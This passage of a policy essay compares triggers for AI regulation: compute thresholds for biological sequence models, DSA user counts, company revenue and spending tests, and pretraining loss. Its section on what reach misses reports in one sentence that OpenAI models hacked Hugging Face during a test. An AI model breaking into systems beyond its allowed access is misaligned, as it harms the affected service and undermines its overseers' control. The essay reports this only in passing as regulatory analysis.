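By contrast, the 2023 order set a lower threshold for one narrow type of model, those trained "using primarily biological sequence data". The threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one. Biological sequences are strings of letters that stand for the units of DNA, RNA or proteins. Models trained on them can predict a protein's shape or propose new proteins, and they need far less compute than chatbots. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) warned that rules written for large language models might not work well for such tools, partly because they need less compute and partly because their developers often release them openly.

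A DNA model trained with 10^24 operations was ten times over the American order's threshold. Under the EU's later test, the Commission would presumably treat the same model like the weather model, because it generates neither language nor pictures. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but only as a factor in deciding whether a model that is already general-purpose poses a systemic risk.

Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, written while the order was in force, found one model clearly over the threshold and more than a dozen others within a factor of ten of it. The model over the threshold was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap. It has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10^23 operations.

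The order didn't define "primarily". Epoch AI read it as a majority of the training data and pointed out that a large general model could then be trained on every known protein sequence without meeting the condition. A model trained with 10^25 operations is typically trained on about ten trillion tokens, while public databases hold about seven billion protein sequences. On the rough assumption that the average sequence is 200 tokens long, they add up to 1.4 trillion tokens, or 14% of the training data. Such a model might match or outperform a smaller specialised model that had to be reported.

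A developer could deliberately raise its model's threshold a thousandfold at modest cost. If the developers of xTrimoPGLM-100B added slightly more than a trillion tokens of ordinary text, proteins would become a minority of the data, and the threshold would rise from 10^23 to 10^26. Training compute would double to about 1.2 × 10^24 operations. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the extra 6 × 10^23 operations would cost about $400,000. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a newer survey, puts the cost of a run of 10^24 operations in the high millions of dollars, so the extra compute would cost several million.

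The developer might not need that much text. The order didn't specify whether to measure the mix in tokens, letters or files. Protein models usually read one letter per token, while a token of English is about four letters long. If the developer measured in letters, a little over 250 billion tokens of text would outweigh a trillion tokens of protein.

This threshold rewarded developers for adding other training data, much as Japan's fuel-economy standard rewards carmakers for adding weight. The added data might also work against the purpose of the rule. A model that has learned both proteins and English can take instructions in plain language, which could make it easier to use for a person with little training in biology.

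A drafter could close this gap by counting the amount of biological data instead of its share, for example by applying the 10^23 threshold only to the compute spent on biological sequences. The general model above would have spent 14% of 10^25 operations on proteins, or 1.4 × 10^24, well over the threshold. Adding text to the training data wouldn't bring it under, because the compute spent on proteins would stay the same. The drawback is that a very large chatbot might cross the threshold just because its training data contained some gene databases. At 10^26 operations, 0.1% of the data would be enough.

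This change would still not fix the index. Epoch AI's newer survey of 1,196 biological models finds that progress depends more on data availability and quality than on compute. Reported training compute ranges from 10^17 to 10^24 operations, so a threshold of 10^23 misses most of that range. About a fifth of the models are fine-tuned from existing ones, most often ESM-2, a family of protein models. Voluntary precautions don't make up for this, since only 1.4% of the biological models other than leading chatbots have any documented safeguards.

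A trigger based on the kind of sequences in the training data would be more closely tied to the danger. Developers of Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3, two large biological models, already filter out some sequences from viruses and other pathogens. A rule that applied only to models trained on such sequences would give other developers a reason to filter them out too. But when a developer publishes the weights, someone else can add the missing data through fine-tuning, as Epoch AI warns. The rule would have to cover that person too, and a university group fine-tuning a model is much harder to find than a company training one.

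### Which attribute is harder to change

Modality is harder to change than parameter count if the rule defines modality by what a model produces. Customers buy a chatbot for its text and a video generator for its video, so a company that removed that output would lose the product. Customers rarely know or care how many parameters a model has, and a developer can change the count before training by choosing a different design, often with little loss of ability and sometimes with lower computing costs.

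The advantage disappears when modality is defined by the mix of training data, as it was in the order. Customers don't see that mix either, and adding text costs developers little compared with giving up the product. So a modality rule should be based on outputs or on absolute amounts of data.

A trigger that is hard to manipulate can still be a poor guide to risk. Nearly every commercial chatbot generates text, so modality doesn't distinguish the dangerous ones, and the Commission needs the compute threshold to narrow the group. In *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (2025), Dinah van der Geest of the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19 argues that harm depends on how people use a system. The example given is the Dutch tax agency's risk-profiling algorithm, a simple system that wrongly flagged many families for benefits fraud. Neither parameter count nor modality would have singled it out.

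### Predicted and documented responses

Van der Geest also predicts that developers may deliberately optimise models to stay below technical limits. Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, similarly expect compute triggers to push companies towards efficient but less transparent models, or to countries with looser rules. They would focus mainly on training data and intended use instead. Neither article gives an example of a developer that has changed a model to avoid such limits.

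The models that best illustrate the loopholes, Galactica-120B and Chinchilla, came out in 2022, a year before the order, so they aren't evidence of gaming. Galactica-120B, a language model trained with more than 10^23 operations, included protein and gene databases in its data, but Epoch AI concluded that it probably escaped the biological threshold because most of its data was text. Chinchilla is an example because of its low parameter count.

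Bunching just below the EU's 10^23 threshold would be as hard to detect as bunching below 10^25, because outsiders can only estimate most models' training compute. Researchers had almost nothing to study at the biological threshold, because the US executive order that set it lasted only 15 months and few biological models came close to it.

The biological threshold ended with the order. Three states have since written a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations into law, but none of them revived the biological threshold or added one based on parameter count. A model like xTrimoPGLM-100B would need about 170 times as much training compute to reach those states' threshold.

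## User counts as a trigger

A developer has less direct control over a model's user count than over its parameter count, because the public decides whether to use the model. A company can only lower its user count by turning customers away or, much more cheaply, by counting them differently. The longest-running test of this is the EU's Digital Services Act, whose user threshold the European Commission has applied since 2023.

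The Act covers search engines and online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, count as "very large" and have much heavier duties. These include assessing and reducing risks to elections, public health and minors, undergoing independent audits, opening data to researchers, and paying the Commission an annual fee (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Commission can fine a very large service up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Smaller services answer to national regulators.

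### Who counts

The Act counts "active recipients", who don't need to have an account. The definition quoted in Apple's *European DSA Recipients of Services Report* covers anyone who views or listens to something on the platform at least once in the period, or who posts something.

The EU's General Court applied this definition strictly in a 2025 ruling on the fashion retailer Zalando. According to Garot's *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)*, a platform can't leave out people who never registered, bought nothing, refused cookies or used the app instead of the website. It may exclude accidental visits and, where possible, bots, and it should count each person only once. The court noted that the minimum length of a visit can range from 3 to 45 seconds, depending on the service. A platform that could justify 45 seconds instead of 3 would report fewer users without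 changing its product.

LinkedIn's entry in the European Commission's *List designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* shows how much people without accounts can affect a user count. LinkedIn reports 45.2 million logged-in users, barely above the threshold, and 132.5 million logged-out visits. Since one person can make many visits, the total could be anywhere from 45 million to almost 178 million people.

To narrow that range, platforms would have to recognise the same person across devices, and the Act doesn't allow them to track people for this purpose. Counts can therefore be too high. The court accepted this, reasoning that an undercount defeats the law's purpose but an overcount does no harm when the count is only used to decide whether a service is above a threshold. Overcounting does matter, however, for the annual fee, which rises with the number of users.

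### How the Commission designates a service

Every platform and search engine has to publish its user count every six months. The Commission can rely on that figure, ask for another, or use any other information it has. Once it designates a service as very large, the service has four months to comply with the extra duties. To lose the designation, a service has to stay under 45 million users for a full year. The Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, a pornography site, in May 2025, and the extra duties stopped four months later.

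The system depends heavily on honest reporting. Roblox, the games platform, declared 46.6 million users, and the Commission designated it in August 2026. Rijo (2026) notes in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* that this was the smallest margin of any designated service except the pornography site XNXX, which is listed at exactly 45 million. (LinkedIn's logged-in count is closer to the threshold, but it excludes logged-out visitors.) Roblox would have avoided designation with only 3.5% fewer users, but it still reported the higher figure.

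Other companies may have been less open about their user counts. After the first counts came out in February 2023, the digital-rights group Access Now compared them with companies' marketing material and financial reports. It concluded in *VLOPs or flops* that several companies seemed to have deflated their numbers. Access Now doubted Pornhub's count of 33 million users, for example, because the site had received 2.5 billion visits worldwide in one month. Those visits don't rule out 33 million users, though. If a fifth of the visits came from the EU, each user would have visited about 15 times on average.

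But the Commission came to the same view as Access Now. It designated Pornhub in December 2023, and its list puts the site's users at "above 45" million, a figure the Commission determined itself. Pornhub is challenging the designation in court.

### Telegram's missing number

The messaging service Telegram declared 38 million EU users in early 2023 and 41 million a year later. *EU in touch with Telegram as it nears criterion for EU tech rules* (Reuters, May 2024) reported that the Commission was in contact with the company. If the count had kept growing 8% a year, it would have passed 45 million in spring 2025.

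In August 2024, Telegram stopped giving a user figure and began stating only that it had "significantly fewer than 45 million" users. A Commission spokesperson, quoted by the news site SpaceWar, replied, "What we are asking for is a precise figure." The Commission also acknowledged doubts about the claim. Telegram's *User guidance for the EU Digital Services Act* repeats the phrase for August 2025 and adds that it applies to "some non-essential elements" of the service that may qualify as an online platform.

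Telegram has a legal basis for counting only the users of its public channels, where one person or organisation broadcasts to many, because private messages fall outside the rules for platforms. Access Now's estimate of 135 million EU users in 2021 probably includes people who only send private messages, so it doesn't disprove Telegram's figure. WhatsApp is a better comparison because the Commission designated it in January 2026 for its Channels feature (Lacourt, 2026, *European Commission designates Whatsapp as a VLOP under the DSA*). WhatsApp's declared count is 51.7 million.

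Telegram's user count may miss people who read channels without subscribing. Anyone can view, search and share a public channel, and the legal test is whether people are exposed to content. *What a Growing Telegram Disinformation Network Reveals About the DSA* (Karadzic and Alvarado Rincón, 2026) therefore questions whether the company's figures capture the real audience. It studies 19 linked channels in 19 languages that spread pro-Kremlin disinformation and had over 220,000 subscribers at their peak. A very large platform would have to assess and reduce the risk from such networks, but Telegram only has to deal with illegal content, and much of what these channels post is legal.

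Pressure on the Commission has grown. A member of the European Parliament asked about the user count in March 2025. MLex's *Telegram should face EU probe over facilitating abuse networks, NGOs say* (2026) reported that in April 2026 more than 80 organisations and experts urged the Commission to designate Telegram. Telegram was still not on the Commission's list in November 2026.

Neither Telegram nor the chat service Discord publishes a current user count. Discord reports that the relevant parts of its service are "well below 45 million". The weights of Japanese cars are public, but figures are missing for the services that might be bunching below 45 million.

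### Challenges in court

Zalando has contested the count most directly. It sells its own stock and lets other companies sell through its site, and only the second activity makes it an online platform under the Act. Zalando estimated from the value of partners' sales that about 30 million people a month used the platform, while the Commission counted all 83 million visitors.

The General Court sided with the Commission against Zalando in September 2025. A shopper can see a partner's listing without buying from the partner, so sales are a poor measure of exposure. Zalando also used the same page for some products whether it or a partner was selling them, and customers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size. Because Zalando couldn't tell which visitors had seen partners' information, the Commission could treat all of them as having seen it, according to the Court of Justice of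 the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025).

This rule helps prevent undercounting because it puts a company with poor records at a disadvantage. It also gives companies a reason to keep the regulated part of a service separate and to record who visits it. Zalando now reports 26.8 million users for third-party content and 74.5 million for its own retail. If it can back up the smaller figure, it has a decent argument for removing the designation, even though shoppers would hardly notice a difference.

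Zalando and Amazon also argued that the law should judge platforms by their characteristics instead of their number of users. The General Court rejected this argument in both cases. Both companies appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, and the appeals were pending in October 2026.

Stripchat continued its lawsuit even after losing the designation. Its operator argued that new data showed the site should never have been in the top category (Brandstätter, 2025). The General Court rejected the challenge on 14 October 2026 (InfoEUROPA, *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión*, 2026).

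Meta and TikTok had more success with their challenges to the annual fee. The Commission had calculated their user numbers from outside companies' estimates. The General Court allowed such estimates but annulled the fees in September 2025 because the Commission should first have set out its counting method in a delegated act. It gave the Commission a year to do so and held that the same method must apply for every purpose under the Digital Services Act. The Commission appealed, and by the end of July 2026 it still had only non-binding guidance. A binding method would probably do more to reduce undercounting than any single designation, since it would replace each platform's own choices about seconds, cookies and logged-out visitors.

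### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. OpenAI had made no attempt to stay near the threshold of 45 million monthly EU users. It reported 120.4 million for the six months to September 2025 and 159.1 million by the time of the designation. The latest figure, in OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, is 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026. OpenAI would have to lose more than three-quarters of those users to fall below the threshold.

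The difficult question was whether a chatbot is a search engine. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, but ChatGPT writes an answer instead of returning a list of links as Google does. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that the Commission should look at what the service does for the user. The Commission took a similar view and called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that responds to questions "including by searching the web". It made this decision ten months after OpenAI announced 120.4 million users. ChatGPT must comply by January 2027, a little over two years after its search feature launched.

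OpenAI's figures cover only people who use ChatGPT's search feature. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, call them "only a slice" of ChatGPT's EU users, and note that the Commission hasn't designated the chat function separately. They think the risk assessment may have to cover the chat function as a "related system". If the assessment doesn't cover it, whether someone asking ChatGPT for medical advice is using the regulated service could depend on whether ChatGPT ran a search to answer.

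This hardly matters for ChatGPT, because its search users alone are far above the threshold, but it could matter for a smaller rival. Suppose a chatbot has 80 million EU users and searches the web for 60 million of them. If the company made search a button that only 40 million people pressed, its count would fall below the 45 million threshold, even though the chatbot still had 80 million users. A chatbot with no search feature might not count as a search engine however popular it became.

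### AI laws that count users

The AI Act also uses reach, though less directly. Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk, presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. That is a low threshold in a market with some 30 million businesses. Unlike the Act's compute threshold, it doesn't trigger any duties by itself, because the Commission still has to decide whether to designate the model. Annex XIII also lists the number of registered end users as a criterion, but gives no figure.

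"Registered" is the easiest word to exploit. A model whose weights anyone can download may have no registered users, however many businesses run it. A developer could also sell access to one reseller that serves thousands of companies and claim a single business user. The phrase "made available to" makes that claim harder to defend, because a cloud provider that offers a model to all its business customers has arguably made it available even to those that never try it.

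California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies that make a generative AI system with more than one million monthly visitors or users, if people in the state can use it. These companies must offer a free tool for detecting content their system made and put hidden markers in its images, video and audio. The legislature postponed the start from January to August 2026. Counting visitors is better than counting only registered users because it includes people without accounts. But the threshold applies to each system separately, and the law doesn't specify whether the users must be in California.

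A company with 1.4 million monthly users could release its image generator as two apps, one for photographs and one for cartoons, with 700,000 users each. Whether these are one system or two is debatable, particularly if both run on the same model. The company could also sell the model to other companies and let them run the apps. The law requires covered companies to make their licensees keep the hidden markers, but a developer that reaches the public only through other companies can argue that it has too few users of its own to be covered.

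Some laws have no user threshold. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators of any size to have a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts. A threshold would make little sense there, because a chatbot that mishandles such a conversation does the same harm to the person whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million.

### Stopping a company from splitting its service

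The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology companies, applies to "gatekeepers". One test for gatekeeper status is having a service with at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Article 13 forbids a company to divide up its services "through contractual, commercial, technical or any other means" to get under the thresholds, and the Commission can still designate a company that does so as a gatekeeper.

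Suppose a company has an AI search service with 60 million EU users and replaces it with one app for work and one for home. Each has 35 million users, and 10 million people use both. Neither app reaches 45 million, but a regulator with a clause like Article 13 could treat them as one service with 60 million users. (Adding the two counts would give 70 million, because it counts the 10 million twice.)

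| Law | User threshold | Do people without accounts count? | Rule against splitting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | 45 million a month in the EU | Yes | No |
| AI Act, Annex XIII | 10,000 registered business users in the EU | No | No |
| California AI Transparency Act | Over 1 million a month | Yes | No |
| Digital Markets Act | 45 million a month and 10,000 businesses a year in the EU | Yes | Yes |

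Article 13 has limits because a regulator has to show that the company split the service to escape the law, and companies do have products that are really separate. The Commission treated Facebook, Messenger and Marketplace as distinct services when it designated Meta as a gatekeeper. In June 2026 the General Court annulled the designation for Marketplace and upheld the one for Messenger, according to SCL's *General Court annuls decision designating Meta as a gatekeeper for Marketplace* (2026).

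The clause also wouldn't help with Telegram, where the dispute is over how to count one service's users, or with a developer whose model reaches people through other companies' apps. A drafter could make AI developers add up the users of every product that runs on their model. The developers' customers would have to report their own user counts, and nobody could remove duplicates across those counts without sharing people's identities. The total would be too high, but the General Court's reasoning about overcounts would also apply to it.

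### What reach misses

For many harms, reach is a reasonable guide. The number of people harmed by a service is roughly

users × chance that the service harms any one of them

If two social networks recommend similar posts in similar ways, the second factor is about the same for both, and the one with ten times the users probably does about ten times the harm. The General Court reasoned similarly about marketplaces, which can expose a large part of the population to dangerous products. Reach also drifts much less than compute. Forty-five million people is about the same share of Europeans every year, and the Commission can adjust the number if the population changes.

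AI may still weaken the link between a platform's user count and its influence over time. Someone who reads ChatGPT's summary of a Reddit discussion has seen what Reddit's users wrote, but probably counts only as a user of ChatGPT. If more people read the web this way, platforms' user counts will fall faster than their influence, even if no one is trying to avoid the law.

The larger problem is harm that one user can do to many others. In a hypothetical case, a popular chatbot has 100 million users, one in a million of them wants help with a serious attack, and its safeguards stop 99.9% of attempts. Of the 100 attempts, an average of 0.1 succeed. If everyone the chatbot refuses moves to an obscure model with 200,000 users and no safeguards, about 100 attempts succeed there. The obscure model has a five-hundredth of the users and leads to about a thousand times the harm, yet it is below both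 the California and the EU thresholds.

User counts also become available too late to trigger security measures during development, and some models are never released to the public. A company may keep a model for its own staff to use in research. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 did so during a test, so the danger didn't depend on how many customers they had. Annex XIII's other criteria wouldn't necessarily fill this gap, because the AI Act's duties fall mainly on companies that place a model on the EU market.

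## Company revenue and size as triggers

A rule tied to company size can cover a model that no customer uses, because a developer is just as large before it releases the model as after. Governments already use company size to decide who must follow many tax, labour and environmental rules, so there is evidence on how companies respond. The best-known study concerns France, where a company takes on many duties when it reaches 50 employees.

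### French companies at 49 employees

Until recent reforms, a French company that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council (an elected staff body with its own budget), a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing scheme. It also had to send the labour ministry monthly details of its employment contracts. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimated the cost of these duties from the sizes of French companies in tax returns from 1995 to 2007.

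Their method uses the fact that the number of companies usually falls steadily with size. They estimate that without the rules at 50 workers, manufacturers with 20 workers would be about 3.5 times as common as those with 40, which would be about 3.5 times as common as those with 80. This pattern makes a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, but the French line breaks at 50, with too many companies just below that size and too few just above it. From about 59 workers, the line continues with the same slope but lower down.

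The lower line is the most informative part. A company with 200 employees has no hope of getting under 50, so it responds to the extra cost by employing somewhat fewer people than it otherwise would. Garicano and colleagues convert the drop into a tax rate:

1 + tax rate = T^(−(1 − θ)/(β − 1))

T is the height of the line beyond the break, as a share of its height if there were no break. β is the slope, about 1.8, and θ measures how much output grows when a company adds workers. If θ is 0.8, as assumed here, twice the workers produce about 1.7 times the output. A line about 9% lower then implies that the rules cost larger companies as much as a 2.3% tax on wages. If θ were 0.5, the same drop would imply a 5.9% tax, so the estimate depends heavily on a number that is hard to measure.

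Under the 2.3% estimate, the rules cost a company with 50 workers about a fifth of one worker's annual wage, and a company with 200 workers nearly four workers' annual wages. Companies that would otherwise have had 50 to 58 workers are better off stopping at 49.

Garicano and colleagues estimate that the French rules cost 3.4% of GDP, mainly because wages don't fall enough to offset them and unemployment rises instead. If wages were fully flexible, the cost would be 1.3% of GDP. Nearly all of that would be time and money spent on compliance, and only 0.02% of GDP would be lost because companies are the wrong size. Small companies gain because they pay slightly lower wages and are exempt from the duties, while workers and large companies lose.

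### Shrinking or under-reporting

Companies report their own headcount on their tax returns. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) recalculates headcounts from social-security records, which list each employee, and finds that the cluster of companies at 49 employees disappears. Under-reporting was common at every size, but the share of companies doing it rose from about 50% to 70% at the 50-employee threshold. Companies with 50 employees were unusually likely to leave out exactly one, and companies with 53 exactly four, which brought both to 49.

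Under-reporting carries little risk, because the tax office generally doesn't use the headcount to calculate tax and so doesn't check it. But in practice the duties follow the declared number. The share of companies with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% at a declared size of 50, but not at an actual size of 50. Askenazy and colleagues think this is because unions and employees can look up the declared figure but can't see the records needed to calculate the legal one. One group of employees sued in 2009 for a share of their company's 2005 profits and won in 2017, after one auditor had counted 50.31 workers in a crucial month and another 49.98.

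Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, defend the earlier estimate, which comes from a paper Van Reenen co-wrote. They note that up to 18% of the hours in the social-security records are estimated and that the records omit agency workers, so company sizes rebuilt from them could blur a real pile-up at 49 employees. They also argue that the cost estimate doesn't depend on the exact spike there, because it comes mostly from the lower line for bigger companies.

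A newer analysis by France Stratégie, a government policy institute, supports parts of both accounts. Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025), in *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l'approche des seuils d'effectif ?*, counted 1,213 companies with 49 employees and 537 with 50 in the 2018 tax returns, but saw no marked pile-up in the social-security data. They did find about 4,400 more companies with 30 to 49 employees than expected, and these companies grew slightly more slowly than others. If all the extra companies had crossed the threshold, France would have had 15% more companies with at least 50 employees in 2018. Mikayelyan and colleagues also looked for signs that companies were splitting into subsidiaries, replacing workers with machines or using more apprentices and trainees, and found none.

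Most of the spike at 49 therefore probably came from companies misreporting their size to avoid the requirements. Some companies seem to hold back their growth, but the effect is modest and starts well below 50 employees. The 3.4% figure is probably too high, since it assumes that companies above the threshold comply, but more than half of those with around 70 employees had not reported a works-council election.

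The theory paper *Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* (2026) finds that taxpayers have no incentive to manipulate the data used to classify them if officials verify those data correctly. This is consistent with the evidence from France, where the pile-up appears in the figure that nobody checks.

Companies don't always cluster just below a size limit. *Adults in the room?* (2023) studied small Norwegian companies that could drop their yearly audit if they stayed under limits on revenue, assets and employees, and found no visible bunching at the revenue limit. Selling less to stay under that limit would probably lose a company more money than it would save by dropping the audit. The study couldn't test the employee limit, because two half-time workers are one employee under the law but two in the data.

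### California's revenue condition

California's AI law, SB 53, measures company size by revenue. A compute threshold determines which companies are frontier developers, but the heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to "large" frontier developers. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, these are developers that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Frontier developers with less revenue must still issue transparency reports, which the law firm ZwillGen says cover substantially modified frontier models as well as new ones.

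SB 53, California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), defines an affiliate as anyone who directly or indirectly controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control. Suppose a laboratory earns $100 million a year and belongs to a company that earns $450 million. Their combined revenue of $550 million makes the laboratory a large developer. If the company held a minority stake without control, only the laboratory's own revenue would count. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that affiliates could include major investors, but under the statutory definition that depends on whether the investor has control.

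Few AI companies would turn away customers to keep their annual revenue under a $500 million threshold. If the safety requirements cost $5 million a year and each extra dollar of sales brings 50 cents of profit, giving up more than $10 million of sales costs more than complying. Only a company heading for revenue between $500 million and $510 million would save money by turning customers away, and if it is growing fast, it will pass the threshold the next year anyway. It could get the same one-year delay at a lower cost by moving a contract from December to January.

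Because the law uses the previous year's revenue, its duties take effect late even when a company isn't gaming the threshold. A company that earns $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 doesn't become a large developer until January 2028. France allows far more time, because since 2020 a company has counted as crossing a threshold only after five consecutive years above it. Mikayelyan and colleagues think this has probably made managers less anxious about growing. In AI, several generations of models could pass in five years.

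Because the New York and Illinois laws follow California's, a company that counts as large under one of the three laws probably counts as large under all of them. Congress hasn't passed any of the federal bills, so it is still undecided whether a national law would have a revenue condition.

### Joining conditions with "and" or "or"

California's heavier duties apply only to developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. The table shows how these thresholds affect five hypothetical organisations.

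| Organisation | Largest training run | Yearly revenue | Over both limits ("and") | Over either limit ("or") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory | 3 × 10^26 | $5 billion | Yes | Yes |
| New laboratory | 2 × 10^26 | $40 million | No | Yes |
| Efficient laboratory | 6 × 10^25 | $5 billion | No | Yes |
| Supermarket chain | None | $20 billion | No | Yes |
| University group | 10^22 | None | No | No |

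SB 53 still requires the new laboratory to publish transparency reports, but it places no requirements on the efficient laboratory, however capable its models are, because that laboratory never meets the law's definition of a frontier developer.

"And" also makes avoidance cheaper. Let D be the cost of the duties, and let x and y be the costs of staying under the compute and revenue limits. A developer gains by avoiding the rule if

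- with "and", the smaller of x and y is less than D
- with "or", x + y is less than D

Suppose complying with the duties would cost a developer $10 million, training smaller models would cost it $6 million, and holding down its revenue would cost it $200 million. If the duties apply only to developers that exceed both the model-size and revenue thresholds, it trains smaller models and saves $4 million. If exceeding either threshold is enough, it would have to stay under both to avoid the duties, which would cost $206 million, so it complies.

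If better training methods bring the compute used to train a rich company's best models below 10^26 operations, a rule that requires both high compute and high revenue stops covering the company, even though its revenue hasn't changed. A rule that requires either one still covers it.

If a rule applies to any company that has high revenue or meets some other condition, it can cover a supermarket chain, even though revenue from groceries has nothing to do with catastrophic risk from AI. Each condition joined by "or" has to justify regulation by itself, so a drafter who uses "or" needs a measure of size that only AI developers can reach.

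### Regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on the most advanced AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and say that a law could instead count spending on computing alone.

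A condition based on what a company "plans to spend" avoids the delay in California's revenue condition. A new laboratory that raises $3 billion and starts training would be covered in its first year, before it has sold anything.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue in part that training compute has become a poor guide to how capable or dangerous an AI system is. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding but almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Developers also run many small models together on one task, and Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume such a group is less dangerous than one big model.

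Some risks come from a developer's conduct rather than its models' properties. A developer might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. A law that covers the whole company can require it to protect against both. Such a law also avoids the question of when a modified model counts as a new one. The developer could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in its systems, instead of filing a report for each release.

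A law could still use a model-based trigger for company-wide duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, for example, covering all the risky activities of any developer that has trained one model with 10^26 operations. They consider this a sensible intermediate step, although it keeps the problems of counting compute.

Total spending is harder to disguise than the size of a single training run. Suppose a developer spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research, including $200 million on computing for its main training run. If it halves that run's compute and spends the savings on experiments and distillation, its total spending stays at $1.5 billion. No outsider routinely checks how many operations a training run took, but an auditor can compare a company's accounts with outside records of its spending, such as cloud providers' invoices and payroll records.

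The main weakness of a threshold based on research spending is that it is hard to decide which spending counts. A company that spends $1.2 billion could describe $250 million of it as product engineering and fall below the threshold. Large technology companies would probably find this easiest because they do many kinds of research. Tax credits for research create the opposite incentive, since a company that claims them wants more of its spending to count. A law could require companies to report consistent figures for both purposes.

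A drafter should probably exclude safety research from the total, just as they would exclude safety training from a compute threshold, though companies could then mislabel other work as safety research.

### Who escapes a size test

Splitting a company is the obvious way around any size limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking law. A sham split would also be easy to notice because so few companies develop the most advanced AI. French courts can also group related companies and add up their employees, which may help explain why Mikayelyan and colleagues found no sign of companies splitting.

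Work split between truly separate companies is harder to regulate. Mikayelyan and colleagues cite research showing that French companies used subcontractors between 1984 and 2003 to grow without crossing the thresholds. A large technology company could similarly give an independent laboratory $900 million of computing in exchange for a minority stake and the right to use the laboratory's models. Neither California's affiliate definition nor a spending limit of $1 billion would clearly cover that laboratory. A drafter could count computing that a developer receives as a gift or investment toward its spending, at market price, and add together the spending of partners on a joint model.

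State laboratories and groups that release open-weight models for free may have no revenue, in which case California's heavier duties don't apply to them, whatever they build. A spending test would cover them if it counted computing that a government or sponsor provides for free.

A Chinese company could meet either size test, but an American regulator would struggle to inspect its accounts, especially if the company only publishes weights and has no American office. Compute thresholds are also hard to enforce against foreign developers.

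Ball and Ramakrishnan consider under-inclusion a more serious objection than evasion. As training gets cheaper, a company spending $50 million may eventually build a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. It would remain far below a $1 billion threshold without any evasion. They propose spending heavily to make critical infrastructure more resilient, and mention restrictions on possessing such models, which they think would threaten personal liberty. They admit that "we do not have any very good answer" for regulating everything behind the frontier. With a low compute threshold and light duties, a government would at least learn that some of these models exist, so replacing model-based triggers entirely seems unwise.

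A size condition helps keep AI regulation from protecting incumbents. Critics often warn of this effect because large companies can afford lawyers and small ones can't. If duties cost $5 million a year, a company earning $500 million spends 1% of its revenue on them, a company earning $10 billion spends 0.05%, and companies below the limit spend nothing. But the burden is heaviest, relative to revenue, for a company that has just crossed the limit and is trying to catch up with the leaders. California makes the jump smaller by giving some duties to smaller frontier developers too. A further tier at, say, $2 billion would let legislators reserve the most expensive requirements, such as independent audits, for companies that can easily afford them.

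## Limits based on pretraining loss and capability tests

Pretraining loss and capability tests are better guides to a model's capability than revenue or training compute because they measure the model itself. A regulator can't tell from a developer's revenue how capable its next model will be, and training compute becomes a worse guide every year. Loss is a model's error in predicting text it has never seen, and developers measure it after pretraining and before any reinforcement learning. In a capability test, someone gives the finished model tasks, such as breaking into a computer network, and records how many it completes.

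On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits based partly on loss. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that a limit on loss alone would miss some of the most capable models and would be easy to get around.

### How loss works

A pretrained model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Suppose a test text has four tokens, and the model gave the ones that actually came next probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The loss on each token is minus the natural logarithm of its probability:

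| Token | Probability the model gave it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Second | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Third | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The model's loss is the average, 1.15. The token it gave a low probability accounts for half of the total. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 3.2, so the model was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens each time. A better model might give the same four tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2, for a loss of 0.79 and a perplexity of 2.2.

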